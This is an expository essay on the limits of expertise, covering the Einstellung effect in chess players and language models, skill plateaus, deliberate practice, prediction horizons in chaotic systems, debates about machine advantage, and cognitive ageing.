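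Luchins's participants had practised for only a few minutes. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested real experts by showing chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence that serious players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they worked. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter win. Weaker players saw only this second version.

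| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

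Masters who could see the familiar solution did about as well as Class B players who couldn't. The same gap of about three standard deviations appears at the other levels, and a player that far behind has almost no chance of winning a game. Other experts badly underestimated the effect, predicting that 74% of masters would find the short win. The groups were small (18% of the masters is two of eleven), but a second experiment, with four different positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move, produced a similar gap.

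Everyone who missed the short win said they had looked for something better, so the players weren't lazy. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report tracking the eyes of candidate masters on the same problem. While the players believed they were searching for alternatives, their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. The effect also persisted after the familiar solution was removed. Players who had already seen the two-solution version then took 78 seconds to find the short win, compared with 37 seconds for players who had never seen that version.

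These results show that knowledge can block better ideas, but not that people become more rigid as they gain expertise. The grandmasters knew the smothered mate as well as anyone and noticed it first, but all six then found the shorter win within seconds. In a third experiment, on long-term plans, four of the five grandmasters found the best move and none of the seven weaker players did. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that rigidity decreases at the highest levels, probably because the best players also know the less familiar pattern well enough to recall it. Intermediate experts can apparently overcome the effect by continuing to learn.

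*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports another limit to the effect. When the familiar move was good but not the best, 8 of 17 experts chose it, as did 8 of 17 novices. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it. The effect therefore seems most dangerous when the old method works fairly well, as two-fingered typing does, because the expert then sees no reason to look further.

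Changes in rules may cause more trouble. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes experiments in which new tax rules interfered with the reasoning of experienced practitioners, while students learned them quickly. Expert bridge players also adapted worse than novices to deep changes in the game's rules. But the experts still played the altered game better than the novices, and Bilalić and colleagues argue that a game with new rules is a different game, in which nobody is yet an expert.

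### Language models and familiar questions

Language models have learned from an enormous number of standard questions and answers, so they could have the same weakness. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. The researchers then made a version of each riddle without the trick. If the cowboy leaves on Monday, the only explanation needed is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

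Nine language models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly and 50.5% of the real ones. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they nearly always gave a clever answer to a plain question. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that the models' knowledge of riddles caused their errors, as knowledge of the smothered mate caused the chess players' errors. However, the models answered without extended reasoning, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to a literal answer on most of the altered riddles.

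Extended reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, that reverted to standard solutions when researchers slightly changed well-known mathematics problems and puzzles. The models sometimes interpreted the changed condition correctly but didn't use it in their solutions.

The same mistake could hurt someone in medicine. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025). In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which normally suggests a risk of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. Five doctors averaged 66%, and the best model scored 52%. The models date from December 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have changed since.

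*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 5,383 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair are almost identical, but the second contains different key evidence and therefore needs a different diagnosis. When the 15 models tested got the first case right, they repeated that diagnosis for the second between 37% and 66% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5 was the most accurate on the first cases, at 54%, but when it got one right, it repeated that diagnosis for the second case 52% of the time.

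*MedEinst* argues that stronger models form stronger expectations and so become more likely to overlook contrary evidence. Its results support this only weakly. It found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness, and within the Qwen3 family the error rate fell from 54% for a model with 14 billion weights to 43% for one with 235 billion. The test cases were also chosen so that two diagnoses were almost equally likely, so some of the errors may reflect ordinary uncertainty, and no doctors took the test for comparison. Together, the studies make it likely that rigidity can arise in learners without brains. It is less clear whether this rigidity shrinks as machines improve, as it does among chess players.

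### What the remedies cost

Someone who thinks biology sets the limits can reply that machines can escape the dilemma in ways people can't. Engineers can save a copy of a network before training it on anything new, so it never has to lose a skill for good. But separate copies take up more memory with every task, and the system needs a way to choose a copy for each new case. If one copy has learned only task A and another only task B, they also can't combine what they learned for a patient who needs both.

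Replaying old data keeps everything in one network, but takes storage and time. If a network learns 100 tasks of equal size and repeats all the earlier ones whenever it learns another, it goes through 5,050 tasks' worth of training instead of 100. Replaying only a tenth of the old data reduces this to 595, but makes the network more likely to forget unusual cases. The old data also have to be available, which they may not be if, for example, a hospital has to delete its patients' records.

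Repeated passes through the tasks can also save memory. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng found a method that makes c passes and replaces the factor k/ε in their formula with roughly (k/ε)^(2/c), leaving aside some smaller terms. For 1,000 tasks and an error rate of 1%, the factor falls from 100,000 to 100 with five passes and to 10 with ten. This gives machines an advantage, since a person cannot live through the same career ten times, but saving memory this way takes more training.

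Adding capacity works well in the two-weight example. If engineers freeze the fever weight at 1, the rash weight can go to −1 and the network gets both tasks right. But the network then has no free weights for a third task, so it has to keep growing and takes more computation to run. The frozen weights also can't improve if they later prove wrong. Penalising changes to the old weights without forbidding them takes less computation. In the table for task B, a penalty might hold the weights where they were after the first patient. The network would then score a fever alone at 0.75 and a fever with a rash at 0.5, losing a quarter of task A and learning only half of task B.

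Copying helps even less against the Einstellung effect. A machine can clear its context window and start again without its first idea, which the chess players couldn't do. But every copy has the same weights, so the same familiar answer is likely to come up first. In *MedEinst*, Qwen3-32B working alone repeated its old diagnosis in 43% of the altered cases. Two systems in which several instances of the model worked together did so in 40% and 42%, and they got both cases in a pair right less often than the single model did. The paper's own system did better by making the same model look for evidence against each diagnosis, but it still repeated the old diagnosis in 34% of the altered cases. It also needed thousands of extra training cases, corrections from GPT-5 and searches of the medical literature.

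## The view that the limits lie in the training and the task

A two-fingered typist can type for decades without getting faster, and a stockbroker can pick shares for as long without getting better at it. The typist practises in a way that doesn't lead to a better method, and share prices may contain almost nothing that anyone could learn to predict, so neither case needs to be explained by a limit in the brain.

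Both explanations place the limit outside the learner, but they imply different things for machines. If poor methods cause most plateaus, better training would help people too, and part of any advantage machines have would come from how engineers train them. If the task sets the limit, even a perfect learner could not exceed it.

### The telegraph operators

In the 1890s, telegraph operators received messages by listening to clicks and writing down the text. William Bryan, a psychologist, and Noble Harter, a former operator, measured every week how many letters a minute learners could send and receive. Sending speed rose quickly and then levelled off. Receiving speed rose more slowly, and some learners stayed just below the speed they needed for main-line work for weeks before improving again.

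Bryan and Harter explained this with a "hierarchy of habits". Learners first listen for letters, then for words, and later for phrases. A plateau appears when they have almost reached their top speed with letters but still have to concentrate on them, which leaves no attention for whole words. In 1899 they reported testing a student separately on random letters, unrelated words and ordinary sentences. The student's speed on sentences eventually rose above the other two, as it should if the student had begun to hear larger units.

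An operator who takes half a second to recognise a letter and write it down can't receive more than 120 letters a minute, or 24 five-letter words. If the operator could do the same for a whole word in a second and a half, the maximum would be 40 words a minute. More practice with single letters would help only by shortening the half second. But someone new to listening for words will miss many of them, so the better method is slower at first.

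Skilled typists seem to use a similar hierarchy. *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve* describes an outer loop of control that handles language comprehension and passes on one word at a time, and an inner loop that activates all the keystrokes for that word together and puts them in order. The typist handles the word as a chunk, a familiar pattern stored in memory as a single item.

Later psychologists doubted that the telegraphers' plateaus were real. According to *Chapter 07* (2011), a textbook chapter on cognition, Fred Keller of Harvard used the term "phantom plateau" because people believed in plateaus although they seldom occurred. Fitts and Posner found gradual improvement in almost all motor skills and said there were no plateaus. Bryan and Harter had followed only a few learners, so a run of bad weeks could have produced a plateau by chance.

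But averages can hide real plateaus. Suppose ten learners practise for ten months, and each gains 10 letters a minute every month except one, when they gain nothing. If that month is different for each learner, the group's average rises smoothly by 9 letters a minute every month. The brain-training records in which Donner and Hardy found breaks are better evidence than the telegraph data, because they cover thousands of individual players. Plateaus therefore probably occur in some skills, even if they are rarer than Bryan and Harter's readers came to believe.

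### Plateaus, dips and leaps

*Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (Gray and Lindstedt, 2017) treats a plateau in performance as a place to look for the invention of a new method. Performance stops improving, dips while the learner tries alternatives, and leaps when one of them works. A leap has to take the learner above the level that steady practice would have produced, which Gray and Lindstedt estimate with the power law of practice.

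If a task has no asymptote and a learner starts at 100 seconds with a learning rate of 0.5, the power law predicts 9.1 seconds at trial 120 and 8.2 seconds at trial 150. A learner who takes 12 seconds at trial 120 and 6 seconds at trial 150 has dipped below the predicted performance and then leapt above it. The power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, so such departures are easy to see.

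Gray and Lindstedt reanalysed two classic studies of individual learners and found plateaus and dips that led to leaps. For a third study they used changepoint analysis, a statistical method that finds where the trend in a series of scores shifts, and simple rules for choosing which shifts to examine. The three studies show that the pattern occurs, but they are too few to show how often a plateau ends in a leap.

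Much of the framework came from games. A National Academies biography of Gray describes studies of players in the laboratory and at regional and international tournaments, as well as records from millions of players of the online game League of Legends. Games are useful because a computer can record every move. A researcher who finds a leap can check whether the player had started doing something new, which was impossible with Bryan and Harter's weekly totals.

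Tetris, in which players fit falling pieces into rows, shows why a better method can produce a dip in performance. In Nintendo's version, clearing one row earns 40 points at the starting level and clearing four at once earns 1,200. Ignoring the bonuses for higher levels, a hundred rows are worth 4,000 points cleared singly and 30,000 cleared in fours. But to clear four at once, the player has to build a tall stack with a gap down one column and wait for a long bar. Someone new to this method may lose after clearing only a dozen single rows and score 480.

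Tetris players also got past a supposed limit by changing their technique, as high jumpers did with the Fosbury flop. At level 29 of the Nintendo game, a piece falls the full height of the board in a third of a second. Holding down the direction button moves it about ten columns a second, so it can travel three columns before it lands, but it needs up to five to reach the edge. Players called this level the kill screen because they thought nobody could get much further. Then some players learned to tap the button faster than it repeats when held down. Around 2020, others began drumming on the back of the controller with several fingers, which presses the button 20 times a second or more. In December 2023, a 13-year-old, Willis Gibson, reached level 157, where the program crashed.

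The framework explains permanent plateaus less well. A player who has stopped looking for new methods and a player who is about to find one can have the same scores for months. A dip in scores may also come from tiredness or boredom. Researchers can use Gray and Lindstedt's method to decide where to look for a discovery, but they still need to find out what the player did.

### Good enough and automatic

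*Plateaus and Asymptotes* describes how researchers in the 1980s worried about experts who stayed at a mediocre level, and disagreed about the cause. Those who designed computer systems blamed the systems. They called the problem the paradox of the active user, in which users are too busy getting work done to learn the commands that would let them work faster. Psychologists blamed training, and some of them turned to deliberate practice, which is effortful training designed to correct specific weaknesses, with immediate feedback.

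Ericsson gives the best-known version of the psychologists' explanation. He argues that people stop improving once their performance is good enough and automatic, and he calls this "arrested development". By then they no longer control the individual steps. Most adults, for example, can't describe how they tie their shoelaces. Repeating an automatic action strengthens the processes that already produce it, so experience alone no longer helps.

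Experts avoid plateaus by working on tasks that they can't yet do reliably but could master within hours. *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?*, a forum post on skill plateaus, gives the example of a coach who corrects a player's grip during a drill. After a few dozen repetitions the new grip is automatic and the player can move on to another weakness. An ordinary match gives much less opportunity for this, because the player has to think about everything at once and can't risk trying a grip that is worse at first.

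This seems to contradict Bryan and Harter, who thought that learners had to make their lower habits automatic before they could get off the plateau. The two accounts are compatible if automaticity frees attention and the outcome depends on how the learner uses it. A telegraph operator who no longer has to think about letters can start listening for words or, if already fast enough for the job, think about something unrelated.

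Ericsson cites evidence that length of experience only weakly predicts performance after the first two years in a job. General physicians get worse at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer it has been since their training. Pilots, however, handled real emergencies more reliably if they had already practised the same emergency in a simulator. Ordinary flying had given them little chance to practise it.

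An older case suggests that many workers have room to improve. *People generally develop skills to a plateau and then stop*, by Matuschak, describes an 1896 study in which a researcher gave experienced typesetters a speed test every day. They got faster without any other inducement, so their earlier speed was clearly not their limit. Some of the gain may have come from trying harder, so it doesn't show how far training could have taken them.

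Changes over generations support this view on a larger scale. In the thirteenth century, Roger Bacon thought that nobody could master mathematics in less than 30 or 40 years with the methods of the time. High schools now teach roughly equivalent material. Ericsson notes that Olympic swimmers from the early twentieth century would not qualify for competitive high school teams today. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay on data and intelligence, adds the example of literacy. For most of history, few people could read. Brains have hardly changed since then, so modern literacy rates show that the cause was a lack of teaching.

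Machines can stop improving for a related reason. A training algorithm keeps going past an acceptable level unless an engineer stops it, but it needs an error to correct. In the two-weight example, learning would stop once every score matched the right answer. A network that already gets full marks on its training tasks learns nothing more from them, even if a harder test would reveal serious weaknesses. Engineers can then set harder tasks, if they have a way to score them.

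That condition also restricts deliberate practice, because a coach can't correct a mistake that nobody can identify. Sotala points out that Ericsson himself limits the idea to fields with objective measures of performance, highly developed skills and competition to improve on existing methods. This leaves out many modern jobs, including teaching, engineering and business management.

### Fields that produce poor experts

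In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions by how well their experts perform, based on what earlier researchers had agreed about them. The good performers included weather forecasters, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians, accountants and grain inspectors. The bad performers included clinical psychologists, astrologers, court judges, personnel selectors, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers. The second group is hardly less intelligent or less educated than the first, so Shanteau looked for the cause in the work. Sotala illustrates the differences with two of the professions:

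| | Weather forecaster | Intelligence analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The same kinds of measurement every time | Different clues in each case |
| Task | Repeats daily | May be unique |
| Feedback | Quick and clear | May never arrive |
| Subject | Physical quantities | Often a matter of interpretation |

Sorting professions into good and poor performers is crude. Accountants count as good performers on Shanteau's list, but Ericsson cites research in which auditors' evaluations became less accurate with experience. A single job can contain some tasks that people learn well and others that they don't, so it is more useful to compare tasks than whole professions.

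In 2009 two psychologists with very different views of experts tried to settle when their intuition deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people like the fire lieutenant, who make good decisions in seconds. They agreed on these conditions:

1. The field has high validity, which means that there are stable relationships between cues that people can identify and what happens next, or between those cues and the results of possible actions.
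2. The person has had prolonged practice in the field.
3. The feedback during that practice was quick and unequivocal.

Kahneman and Klein considered medicine and firefighting fairly valid, but judged validity to be close to zero for predicting the prices of individual shares and for long-term political forecasts. To show how unpredictable history can be, they imagined that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how. A field can also be valid and still very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best moves reliably improve the chances of winning.

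A failure of the second or third condition is a problem with training. If analysts never hear how their cases turned out, for example, someone could start keeping records. A failure of the first condition is a problem with the task itself, and it limits how accurate any learner can be. If the only useful cue about an outcome is right 60% of the time, no person or machine relying on that cue can be right more often than that.

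A weak cue is also hard to discover. An expert needs about 100 cases to clearly distinguish a success rate of 60% from the 50% that guessing would give. At 20 cases a year, that takes five years. For a cue that is right 51% of the time, the number rises to 10,000 cases, or 500 years. A program with 10,000 old records could find the same cue in an afternoon. Machines may therefore be able to learn some fields in which people never become experts, although the cue would still be right only 51% of the time.

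Even that ceiling could be worth reaching. Someone who makes 10,000 even bets of a dollar and wins 51% of them can expect a profit of $200, give or take about $100 from ordinary luck. A tiny advantage becomes fairly dependable when a learner can use it thousands of times, but it is worth very little in a single decision, such as whether to start a war.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Some tasks are difficult because small errors grow. A forecaster never knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and in a chaotic system a slight initial difference keeps multiplying. Let ε₀ be the error in the first measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time t, the error is:

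ε(t) = ε₀·e^(λt)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance, Δ. Setting ε(T) equal to Δ gives Δ/ε₀ = e^(λT). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing by λ gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/ε₀)

The horizon depends on the logarithm of the measurement error, so reducing the error extends it surprisingly little. Halving the error ε₀ adds ln(2)/λ, the time an error takes to double, however good the measurements already were.

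Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, so λ is about 0.35 per day, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 4 degrees:

| Error in the first measurement (degrees) | Useful forecast (days) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.125 | 10 |
| 0.0625 | 12 |
| 0.00025 | 28 |

Measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast from 8 days to 28. Extending it to 38 days would require a measurement error almost 33,000 times smaller than the original. The gains may be even smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems.

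The formula assumes that the forecaster has a perfect model of the atmosphere and enough time to run it. Sotala notes that the accuracy of long-term predictions depends on the model and the available computation as well as the data. A forecaster with a bad theory can improve a lot before the growth of errors becomes the main obstacle. The rate λ also varies greatly between systems. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because errors in the planets' positions take millions of years to multiply in this way.

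A learner that can act may not need to predict far ahead. Someone who measures the temperature every morning starts each day with an error of 0.25 degrees, which grows to only 0.35 by the next morning. Thermostats and pilots use the same kind of correction. The limit on prediction therefore matters most when nobody can adjust a decision later.

### Arguments against a large machine advantage

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence drew on unpredictability in a 2016 discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In Sotala's summary, the argument is that extra intelligence has limited benefit beyond a certain point, because a learner would need exponentially more resources to evaluate possibilities. The horizon formula makes this plausible for chaotic systems. It is less clear that the argument holds for tasks such as proving a theorem, where the facts don't change while the learner works,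 or designing a bridge, where engineers choose a structure whose behaviour they can predict.

*Limits to Learning* attributes the limits to a shortage of data. On this view, new knowledge comes from trial and error, so a machine would depend on slow experiments just as people do. The essay asks whether the reader would prefer an IQ of 200 or immediate access to all the research papers of the next 50 years. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, overtook centuries of human experience within days, but a computer can generate almost unlimited practice games from the rules of Go and cannot generate reliable data about a new drug in that way.

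This is a good argument against instant mastery of everything. It is a weaker argument for a ceiling on expertise, because learners also differ in sample efficiency, which is how much they improve for each example or hour of experience. Two scientists can learn very different amounts from the same results, and a better learner can also choose more informative experiments.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, argued more broadly that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them. As evidence, he claimed that people with an IQ of 170 are no more likely to make a great impact in their fields than people with an IQ of 130. He also argued that science already improves itself by producing tools for more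 research, yet has progressed at a roughly steady rate while the effort put into it has grown exponentially.

The claim about IQ is doubtful, because the study of precocious youth found large differences in achievement even within the top 1%. The claim about science is stronger, because the remaining problems could plausibly get harder as the tools get better. But it depends on how one measures progress. A steady rate for human science could also partly reflect the time each new scientist needs to learn what earlier ones knew, which machines could save by copying weights.

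Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make more specific predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that computers far outplay people at chess, but expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They argue that in many other tasks, much of the error is unavoidable because the outcome is partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the human forecasters work in teams with simple tools.

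These predictions are valuable because they could turn out to be wrong. Their weakness is that nobody can observe irreducible error directly. If the best forecasters are wrong 30% of the time, the irreducible error rate could be 29% or 5%. Each improvement proves that the irreducible rate is lower than the previous record suggested, but a long period without improvement may be just another plateau rather than the limit.

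### Sotala's reply

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but denies that people must be close to them. In one forecasting tournament, the most successful amateurs were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were therefore very unlikely to have reached the limit, although the best ones might have.

Sotala's second point is that validity depends partly on the learner's abilities and tools. Weather forecasting once relied mostly on guesswork because forecasters had few objective cues. With modern meteorological theory, it became one of the fields Shanteau lists as performing well, but theory alone was not enough. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks working out a six-hour forecast by hand. His forecast predicted a huge change in air pressure on a day when the pressure hardly moved.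 Researchers produced the first successful computer forecasts in 1950.

People's behaviour could become more predictable too. Sotala cites a study in which a program used people's Facebook likes to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. Other predictions may become possible only after an unexpected event. The best forecasters couldn't foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Sotala, following Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, thinks that once they had happened, forecasters could have predicted how the United States and the Taliban would respond.

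Machines may also need fewer new experiments than *Limits to Learning* suggests. Chess players learn by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it and checking. Sotala suggests that an AI could do the same with the enormous amount of human conversation on the internet, which would give it quick feedback in a field where people usually get little. But those conversations can't show how someone would have reacted to an argument that nobody made, so the approach works better for predicting ordinary behaviour than for finding new ways to influence it.

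The weather example also supports Lawrence. Forecasters have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade, while their computers have become many times faster each decade. That is about what one would expect if each added day requires multiplying the effort. The forecasters are still people, who use the computers' results. A better tool raises the limit on what people can do if they can use it, so it gives machines a lasting advantage only where people can't understand its output or can't act on it in time.

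## Whether learning slows because the brain decays or because knowledge accumulates

Better methods and tools can help people improve after a plateau at any age, but chess players who keep practising still tend to get worse after middle age. The usual explanation is that the brain wears out. Another is that older people have learned so much that they find it harder to learn new material and take longer to recall old material. Machines have no brain tissue to wear out, but they do accumulate knowledge, so the second explanation could also apply to them.

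### Which abilities fall, and when

Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, such as quick thinking and reasoning about new problems, from crystallised ones, such as vocabulary and well-practised skills. In the traditional account, which the magazine Nautilus summarises, both improve until the early twenties. Fluid abilities then decline for the rest of life, while crystallised ones keep improving, more and more slowly, into the seventies. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* cites Hartshorne and Germine, among others, for research on this lifelong language learning.

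Different cognitive abilities change at different ages. *Cognitive performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations*, a Finnish study of people aged 7 to 92, found that scores for learning and memory peaked before age 20. Working memory and information processing held steady or improved during adulthood and fell only gradually in old age. Reaction time changed surprisingly little.

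The psychologist Timothy Salthouse attributes most of the decline to slower mental operations. *Recognition memory across the lifespan* describes two ways slowness could impair thinking. A listener may spend so long making out the words that no time remains to consider what they imply. The result of one step may also fade before the next step is ready. To multiply 47 by 6, for example, a person has to remember that 40 times 6 is 240 while working out 7 times 6.

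The age at which decline appears to begin also depends on how researchers measure it. A cross-sectional study tests people of different ages at the same time, so differences between generations can look like effects of ageing. Suppose better schooling raises scores by 3 points with each later decade of birth, and nobody's own score changes with age. A 70-year-old will still score 15 points below a 20-year-old. A longitudinal study avoids this by testing the same people repeatedly, but they get better at the test with practice. If practice adds 4 points and ageing takes away 2, their scores rise by 2 points despite the decline.

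*Age and cognitive skills* used repeated tests of literacy and numeracy to separate ageing from differences between generations. Any declines came late, and they weren't inevitable for people who used the skills. *Detection of Age-Related Cognitive Decline Over Short Time Frames* corrected for practice and found that healthy older adults got about 2% worse each year on a test of learning associations, with steeper declines at higher ages. These results are compatible because reading draws on decades of practice, while the memory test requires people to learn something new.

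### Chess careers

Chess is a demanding task that people practise for decades. In *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (2020), Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners used professional tournament games to follow players as they aged. Their data covered more than 24,000 games over 125 years, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit our cognitive peak* (2020). They compared the moves with those of a chess engine, so that players from every year were measured against the same benchmark. Performance rose sharply until the early twenties and then levelled off, peaking at around 35 and going into a sustained decline after about 45.

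Over the long run, the age profile shifted towards younger ages, and the shift followed players' years of birth rather than the years in which they played. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that later generations gained more experience early, perhaps because of digital training. Brains can't have changed much in 125 years, so biology alone doesn't determine how quickly players reach their best, though it could still cause the later decline.

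The measured decline may understate or overstate the effect of aging. Professionals who start losing often stop playing, so those still competing at 60 are probably the ones who have kept their skill best. But older players may also study less, in which case some of the decline comes from lack of practice.

*The joint influence of intelligence and practice on skill development* (Vaci et al., 2019) examined practice directly by tracking chess players throughout their careers. The sample was 90 Austrians, according to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?* The study measured skill in Elo points; an average club player has about 1,600 and a grandmaster at least 2,500. Both practice and intelligence helped players acquire skill and keep it. With the same amount of practice, the more intelligent players learned faster, peaked higher and stopped their decline in old age.

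This result is encouraging for older players, but 90 people is a small sample for working out how two influences combine. Players may also practise more because they are still winning. Elo ratings depend on the opposition, so a player whose moves are as good as ever can lose points when a stronger generation arrives. Comparing players' moves with an engine's avoids that problem.

Chess databases give mixed evidence on whether the most able players decline less with age. An early analysis of the international federation's database found smaller declines among experts. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* later used a larger German database and reports that experts fell further after their peak than weaker players did, roughly in proportion to how far they had risen, but that their decline eventually stabilised.

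### A learner that slows because it knows more

*The myth of cognitive decline* (2014), by the linguistics researcher Michael Ramscar and his colleagues, argues that older people do worse on many tests because they have more memories to search. The team trained computer models of learning on different amounts of material, with far more for the simulated older adults. As Live Science's *The Myth of Age-Related Cognitive Decline* explains, teaching a model more could make it slower to recognise words, even though nothing in the model had decayed.

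Ramscar, Sun and colleagues, in *The mismeasurement of mind*, applied the idea to a memory test that is particularly sensitive to age. People hear pairs of words, such as "jury–eagle", and later try to recall the second word when they hear the first. In data from 400 adults, people in their twenties recalled 78% and people in their thirties 70%. This was the largest drop from one decade of life to the next, and it seems very early for the brain to be decaying.

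The simulation used the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard account of how people and animals learn associations. Like the rule in the fever-and-rash example, it changes each weight in proportion to the error. Ramscar and colleagues first trained the model on the meaningless pairs "jury–eagle" and "baby–summons", ten times each. They then presented "jury–duty" 40 times, "baby–cries" and "baby–eagle" 60 times each, and "jury–summons" 80 times. The link from "jury" to "eagle" weakened and eventually became negative.

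A smaller example shows how a link can fall below zero. Suppose a network predicts "eagle" by adding a weight for the word it has just received to a weight for the general setting, which is always present. "Eagle" follows "baby" half the time and never follows "jury". The weights for the setting and "baby" must therefore add to 0.5, while those for the setting and "jury" must add to 0. If all the weights start at 0 and the two words are equally common, they settle at about 0.17 for the setting, 0.33 for "baby" and −0.17 for "jury". The negative weight reflects what the network has correctly learned, that "eagle" doesn't follow "jury", and training has to undo it before "jury" can become a cue for "eagle".

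Real test scores fit this account fairly well. Three measures taken from large collections of text, including how often the first word appears and how often the two words appear together, explained over 85% of the variation in scores between word pairs in both age groups. They also influenced the older group's scores more.

If experience of a language makes unrelated words harder to connect, people who learned that language later should have an advantage. Ramscar and colleagues then tested this prediction by giving a German test to 20 younger and 20 older native speakers, and to the same numbers of native Mandarin speakers who had learned German as a second language. The older Mandarin speakers did better overall than the older Germans. Among all the older participants, those with doctorates, who had presumably read more, did worse than those without.

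This test is ingenious but not decisive. The "older" participants were only 38 to 53, and people who live and work in a second language may have unusually good memories. The bilinguals' advantage also reversed for the hardest pairs, where having less to unlearn should help most if the theory is right. Ramscar and colleagues suggest that the bilinguals looked for help in Chinese, where the words were just as unrelated. That could be true, but the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result.

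Critics mostly accept that knowledge has some effect but dispute how much it explains. Bownds (2014), in *The myth of cognitive decline with aging?*, considers the argument relevant to recalling words but not to declines in attention or processing speed. Wulff, De Deyne and colleagues (2019), a consortium that included Ramscar, conclude in their review *New Perspectives on the Aging Lexicon* that exposure to language is unlikely to explain everything, given what biologists know about ageing. Ramscar's side doesn't deny that decline can happen in healthy old age, according to an article on the University of Tübingen website.

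Giving older people more time helps to separate lost knowledge from slow retrieval. *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults* reports that adults averaging 74 years old named 17.9 animals in one minute, while adults averaging 52 named 21.2. In another study, which allowed ten minutes, people averaging 71 named 89.6 and people averaging 25 named 90.7, which was no real difference. The older people had apparently not lost the words. But these results could come from either a worn-out brain searching a normal memory or a healthy brain searching a larger one.

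### What a slow response is made of

Most studies of mental speed measure the time from a question to an answer. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* (Theisen, Lerche and colleagues, 2020) lists several reasons why that time could increase with age. Noise in the nervous system might slow thinking itself, but older people might also see less well, move more slowly or want to be surer before they answer.

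A diffusion model can separate some of these causes. It treats a choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence, which drifts towards one of two boundaries. The drift rate, v, is how quickly useful evidence accumulates, and the distance between the boundaries, a, measures caution. The time for everything else, such as seeing the question and pressing a key, is t₀. If the total starts halfway between the boundaries, the average response takes:

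t₀ + (a / 2v)·tanh(av / 2)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−av)), so more caution makes a person slower and more accurate.

von Krause and Radev (2022) and their colleague Andreas Voss fitted a diffusion model to responses from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80. Each person had sorted words and pictures into categories 120 times in an online test. The fastest average responses came at around age 20, but the drift rate rose until 30, stayed roughly level until 60 and only then declined. The slowing before 60 came from more caution and from slower seeing and moving.

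Rounded values that match the study's averages and yearly changes show how this works:

| | Age 20 | Age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate (v) | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Distance between boundaries (a) | 1.80 | 2.24 |
| Time to decide (seconds) | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Time to see and press (seconds) | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Total (seconds) | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Correct answers | 94.5% | 97.2% |

The older person takes about a quarter of a second longer to respond, although they accumulate evidence just as quickly. Two-thirds of the delay comes from caution, which halves the error rate. An employer who saw only the response times would wrongly conclude that the person's thinking had slowed.

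These results weaken the case for early mental decline, but they don't favour Ramscar's explanation either. If searching a larger memory slowed the accumulation of evidence, the drift rate should have fallen during middle age. But the task needed very little knowledge, so it was a poor test of that idea. The study also doesn't rule out biological causes of slowing before 60, because seeing and moving slowed from the mid-teens.

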